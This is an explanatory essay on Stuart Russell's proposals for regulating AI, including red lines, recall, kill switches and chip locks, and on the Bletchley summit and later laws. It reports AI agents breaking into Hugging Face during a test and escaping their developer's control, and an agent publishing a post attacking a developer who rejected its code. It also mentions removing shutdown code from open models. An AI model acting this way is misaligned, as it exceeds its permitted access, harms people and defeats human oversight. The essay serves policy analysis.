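Recalls work only if someone notices the violation. A company that a recall could ruin has a strong reason to hide what happened, and Russell agreed at the hearing that mandatory incident reporting had to come first. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, worried that consumers often ignore recalls. That is less of a problem for a chatbot than for a car, because a company running a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, unless people have already downloaded copies.

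Other speakers at CogX doubted that regulators could keep up. David van Weel, a NATO official, wanted quick regulation but warned that rules based on current AI would be obsolete in two years. Roeland Decorte, who runs an AI start-up, said regulators would never have the expertise to know what is in an individual algorithm. Red lines largely avoid both problems. A regulator enforcing a ban on break-ins only needs to know what a system did, and the ban will still make sense when the models change. But to judge a developer's proof of safety before release, a regulator would need the expertise that Decorte thought it would never have.

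### Weaknesses in the package

Russell conceded in his written testimony that nobody knows how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to one. His red lines substitute for such a rule by prohibiting some things that a system escaping control would probably do. He called them necessary but not sufficient. A system that gained power by persuading people would not cross any of them.

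Recall also comes too late if the harm is irreversible. When Hawley asked the witnesses for their one or two main recommendations, Russell recommended an agency and recall, while Amodei recommended testing and auditing. Amodei wanted new models to pass a set of safety tests before release, including some run by outside parties and government security experts. He accepted recall as a backstop because the science of testing was so young that he expected a dangerous model to pass at least once.

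Amodei's plan would take effect earlier than a recall, but passing a test shows only that the testers found no danger. Russell wanted mathematical guarantees, which would be much stronger if anyone could provide them. In 2023 these still needed years of research, whereas a government could have ordered tests immediately.

Bengio assumed that both approaches would sometimes fail. He calculated that good regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but did not explain at the hearing how he reached that figure. To deal with the remaining risk, he wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to develop countermeasures, including defensive AI. This is the only one of the three main recommendations that would help against someone who had already built a dangerous system in secret. But the laboratories would need powerful AI of their own, and Bengio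 warned that they might create a rogue AI themselves.

The red line on defamation might remove every LLM from the market, because LLMs sometimes invent claims about real people. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and defamed someone in one of every hundred million would cross the line ten times a day, and its developer could not honestly promise that it would never happen again. Russell expected developers to object that compliance was too hard because LLMs have no notion of truth. "This is no excuse," he told the senators. His answer is consistent with his principle, but it means treating a false statement about one person as seriously as help with a biological weapon. A limit on how often a system may defame people would have been easier to defend.

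In his written testimony, Russell mentioned an American radio host who was suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in that case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT's answers might be wrong. Russell had complained that such warnings place the burden on the user.

### The December statement

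On 6 December 2023 Russell sent a shorter paper to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) concentrated on the burden of proof and changed how the red lines would work. In July he had proposed removing systems that crossed one. Now developers would also have to prove before release that their systems would not cross one. This deals with the objection that removal comes too late, but no developer could have supplied such a proof for an LLM.

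He also extended the kill switch to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he said in the same statement that it is "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from open-source models, and someone who can do that could probably also delete the shutdown code. The proposal would need something like his hardware check to be enforceable.

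### What has become law

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation in September 2023. It included licences for developers of advanced models, an independent oversight body and a right to be told when one is dealing with an AI, all of which Russell had supported in July. Congress did not pass it. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. That has not become law either, and the United States still has no federal agency that can license AI developers.

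Some states have acted instead. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws provide the reporting that Russell said must come before recall. They do not make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and the fines are small compared with 10 per cent of revenue.

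Of Russell's proposals, the right to know whether one is interacting with a machine has had the most success. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. California has had a narrower rule for companion chatbots since January 2026.

The EU has also come closest to adopting Russell's recall proposal. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Officials must first assess the model, whereas Russell wanted systems removed immediately if they crossed a known line. The Act also puts the burden of proof on sellers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by making them show before sale that the systems meet its requirements. But the EU has postponed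 those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The clearest result so far on algorithms that kill came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed, without signing a treaty, that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

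The federal government is again relying on voluntary promises. In September 2026 AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Six of them have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Hiring outside auditors goes further than the companies' July 2023 promises, but Russell had asked the Senate to go beyond voluntary steps.

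### A red line crossed

OpenAI's agents crossed one of Russell's red lines in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Recall would not have applied, because the experimental models were not yet on the market. Amodei's proposal to test models before release would not have prevented the break-in, since it happened during a test. The kill switch fits best of the proposals, and OpenAI would have had to use it as soon as it detected the intrusion.

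Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and adding more monitoring. It released GPT-6 Astra the following month. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, asking for court orders to change its practices and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Under Russell's rule, a company with $20 billion in revenue would owe $2 billion, which would take 800,000 violations to reach at California's rate.

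The lawsuit also bears on the problem of concealment. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If this is true, OpenAI withheld information when far less was at stake than a recall and a tenth of its revenue.

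The US government has shown that it can quickly cut off access to a released model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited only undefined national security concerns. Russell wanted recall to give companies an incentive to do the research needed to avoid breaking the rules, but an order like this does not create that incentive because nobody has stated the rule.

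### What he asks for now

Russell returned to the hardware proposal in November 2026, when he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, might within a year be as dangerous as giving weapons to billions of people. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said that users could remove the safeguards and use such models to create biological weapons. He suggested that manufacturers build into chips a security lock that users cannot remove, because nobody can contain the software once it has spread.

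A lock built into chips to restrict what they run would deal with open models better than the shutdown code he proposed in 2023, since a user can edit a downloaded file much more easily than a chip. But US chip policy has so far focused on who may obtain advanced chips rather than what those chips may run. The lock would also have to be added during manufacture, so it would not affect chips already in use, and there are more of those with every year of delay.

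## His part in the events around the Bletchley Park summit

In May 2023, two months before the Senate hearing, Russell told The Times that British ministers were disregarding a warning from their own officials. Earlier that year, the government had asked him to work with it. He said that the Foreign Office had consulted widely and concluded that loss of control was a "plausible and extremely high-significance outcome". Ministers had then announced a regulatory approach that, in his view, treated AI like car manufacturing. Freeman (2023) reported the interview in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'* but quoted no official confirming the Foreign Office's conclusion.

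He also went further than the pause letter he had signed in March. He said that anyone who could not explain how people would keep power over more powerful machines forever should "stop doing the research".

In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak agreed with President Biden that Britain would host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The extinction statement had come out a few days earlier, and Sunak later used its comparison at the summit, saying that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. In September, Russell told the CogX festival that the technology industry had held up regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens", according to Taylor.

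### The Ditchley dialogue

In October Russell convened a meeting of scientists at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, runs Tsinghua's institute for the AI industry. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, published on 31 October, the day before the summit. The signatories included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

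The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would check the leading developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Before deploying a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross a red line, and for the most advanced models they would also have to do this during training. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

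The training requirement went beyond what Russell had said in April, when he described the pause letter as a demand about releasing systems. He now said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

In his December statement to the Senate, Russell explained why he thought governments could also agree. He argued that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, because a system that nobody controls is useless to the country that built it. He pointed to the agreements on nuclear safety and on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and said that an international coordinating body "seems essential".

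This argument is most persuasive to governments that already share his estimate of the danger. A government that puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 1 per cent, and the chance of a rival building it first at 50 per cent, may well decide to race even though it wants to keep control as much as anyone. The CFC precedent is also less encouraging than it looks, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas Russell's assistance games were not ready to replace LLMs.

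He had told the senators in July that the threat from China was somewhat overstated. He was right that the United States had a lead, but it is a short one. In 2026 China's best models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. The Future of Life Institute had defended the pause letter by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, an argument that is much harder to defend now. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so registering every copy, as the Ditchley group wanted, would need Beijing's cooperation.

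### A third of the research budget

Russell also co-authored *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper released in October 2023. His co-authors included Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A revised version of the paper later appeared in *Science* as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

Like the Ditchley group, they asked major technology companies to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, and they asked the same of public funders. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Russell had told the Senate that about $10 billion a month was going into AI. If all of it counted as research and development, a third would be $40 billion a year, about four times the National Science Foundation's budget.

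A company could reach that share partly by relabelling existing work as safety research. The research that Bengio and colleagues wanted includes making models more honest and more reliable in unfamiliar situations, which customers want too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI called alignment "a capability", because nobody can profit from an AI that is likely to act against its users. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to do some of this work anyway, and a spending target would need a strict definition of safety to change much.

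The paper called on governments to introduce mandatory registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and monitoring of supercomputers, and to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and halt their development. It recommended that companies publish "if-then" commitments until laws were in place. A company might promise, for example, that if tests show a model can copy itself to other computers, it will not deploy the model until specified protections are in place.

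Regulation would work the same way. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then accept the same law, since the sceptics would expect its strictest provisions never to apply. But the rules depend on detecting when a model reaches the threshold, and the paper acknowledges that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. The Science version therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks were acceptable.

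Russell was blunter when he spoke to the Guardian about the paper. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said of AI systems, "These are not toys," and called it "utterly reckless" to make them more capable before understanding how to make them safe.

### Outside the gates

On the afternoon of 31 October Russell was the main speaker at a public event in Wilton Hall, next to Bletchley Park. Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* announced 260 places and a livestream. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, was to reply to Russell, followed by a panel that included Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The organisers expected some of the summit's delegates to attend, according to London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*. Both sources are advance notices, so they give the programme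 but don't record what he said.

Russell's attendance at the official sessions is unconfirmed. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attendees, includes the University of California, Berkeley, but no individuals' names, so the university could have sent someone else. In December Russell described a demonstration at the summit in which a member of the UK's AI Safety Institute showed an LLM carrying out a phishing attack on a fictional Harvard student. The LLM wrote a letter about unpaid fees with a link to a fake login page. Russell did not say that he had watched the demonstration. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he credited Russell with making the case for existential risk "eloquently and powerfully" in the run-up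 to the summit, but did not say that Russell attended the sessions.

Russell did not assess the summit's result for the Senate either. His December statement mentioned Bletchley only in connection with the phishing demonstration, although his call for a coordinating body implies that he did not think the summit had created one.

### What the countries agreed

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed problems of control among the causes. In May Russell had accused British ministers of ignoring this danger. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies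 in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not agree to any common rule, deadline or penalty. They noted that national approaches "may differ" and only encouraged companies to be open about their plans for controlling dangerous capabilities. The Declaration contains very little of what Russell and his colleagues had requested in October.

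| | Ditchley statement | *Managing AI Risks* paper | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | At least a third of developers' AI research budgets | At least a third, from companies and public funders | Support for a research network, no amount |
| Registration | Mandatory above a capability threshold | Mandatory for frontier systems | None |
| Proof of safety | Developers must satisfy regulators | Developers must carry the burden of proof | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" |
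| Dangerous systems | Immediate shutdown of all copies | Governments ready to halt development | No agreed response |

Some of the discussions came much closer to his position. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables. The group on loss of control thought greater restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. The scientists' group wanted "non-removable off switches" and new designs that were safe from the start, and said vendors should bear the burden of proof. These are recognisably Russell's proposals, but the summaries do not name the participants, so one cannot attribute the wording to him. The summaries were also not binding.

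The loss-of-control group considered the AI systems of the time "relatively easily controlled", partly because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long-term planning. That reassurance no longer holds, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents planned well enough to break into another company's computers.

On the second day, ten countries and the EU reached an understanding with leading AI companies about testing models for safety, set out in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China, which did not attend that day, was not among them. Sunak said companies would give governments early access to their models, but three had already promised Britain this in June. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak did not explain what was new, or whether testers would get the models' weights or could only send them questions.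 Sunak also announced that the government's AI taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and that Bengio would chair an international scientific report on the risks.

Binding regulation was never one of the summit's goals. Sunak said Britain should understand AI before rushing to regulate it, so British policy had not changed on the point Russell had raised in May.

### Objections to the summit

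Many academics welcomed the Declaration as a first step, but some doubted that it would have much effect. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, said in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Declaration's value might be largely symbolic. He complained that it stretched "safety" to cover everything from catastrophe to the UN's development goals, and said it still had to be turned into regulation. His colleague Robert Trager told the Science Media Centre that the countries had agreed on principles without a roadmap. He thought they had fallen behind the United States, where Biden had just issued an executive order with binding requirements.

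Others again complained that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Lulu Shi, also at Oxford, cited surveillance technologies that already punish marginalised people. Russell and his co-authors argued in their paper that present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies.

Martin strengthened the objection with a precedent. He wrote that one or two decades earlier, governments had worried about a "Cyber 9/11" that barely materialised, and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. The break-in of July 2026 partly supports each side. Autonomous systems acted against their developer's wishes, as Russell had warned, but they did so by hacking, which Martin had wanted governments to prioritise.

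The Declaration focuses less on extinction than this criticism suggests. It discusses bias, privacy and deceptive content before turning to frontier models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that the organisers seemed to have added nearer-term risks late in the process, and she welcomed the change.

Kak complained mainly of "complete industry capture". Felipe Thomaz of Oxford thought the testing agreement would protect the largest companies by requiring government approval for new products, but the agreement was voluntary and required no approval. His objection is stronger against Russell's own plan for licences, which could keep small competitors out unless the rules exempted less capable models. Bengio and colleagues proposed such an exemption for small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

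Martin defended the summit by arguing that the alternative was no meeting at all. He thought critics were judging a conference as if it were a treaty negotiation. Tasioulas had doubts about the summit but considered China's presence perhaps its biggest achievement. Leahy, who had shared the programme with Russell at Wilton Hall, said that Bletchley was where "the groundwork gets laid" for policy made elsewhere. That is a fair description of 2023, but on that view the summit's value depends on what governments did afterwards.

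### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The scientists held further International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing and Venice. Among governments, the safety agenda made the most progress at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised there to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below them. These promises were close to the if-then commitments Russell and his co-authors had requested, but each company chose its own thresholds and no regulator could enforce them.

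The titles of the Seoul summit and the two after it no longer included the word "safety". France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which still tests frontier models. Bengio's scientific report also continued. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), focuses more narrowly than the first on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Governments have kept up the evidence-gathering part of the Bletchley agenda but have done much less about common rules.

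Russell has since become president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris just before the 2025 summit. The Indian broadcaster NDTV identified him by that title when he spoke at its own AI summit, where he said, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." His example was an AI agent that had offered code to a Python software library and, when a developer rejected it, published a blog post accusing him of bias and ego. The agent later removed the post. Its behaviour was unpleasant and came close to one of Russell's red lines, defaming real people, but people could still reject the agent's code.

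He went to the New Delhi summit to persuade governments directly. He told the news agency AFP that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a "total dereliction of duty", as Forster (2026) reported in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He believed the head of every major AI company wanted to "disarm", and said some had told him so privately. He said none could do it alone because investors would fire them.

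If Russell is right about the executives, they need someone to impose the same limits on all of them, and a government can do that within its own borders. But governments also compete with one another. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, noted that India had chosen a largely deregulatory approach and that the Trump administration had tried to scrap most state-level AI rules. Russell still answers, as he did in 2023, that no state benefits from an AI it cannot control. Governments have held four summits so far, and the first three produced only voluntary agreements from companies.
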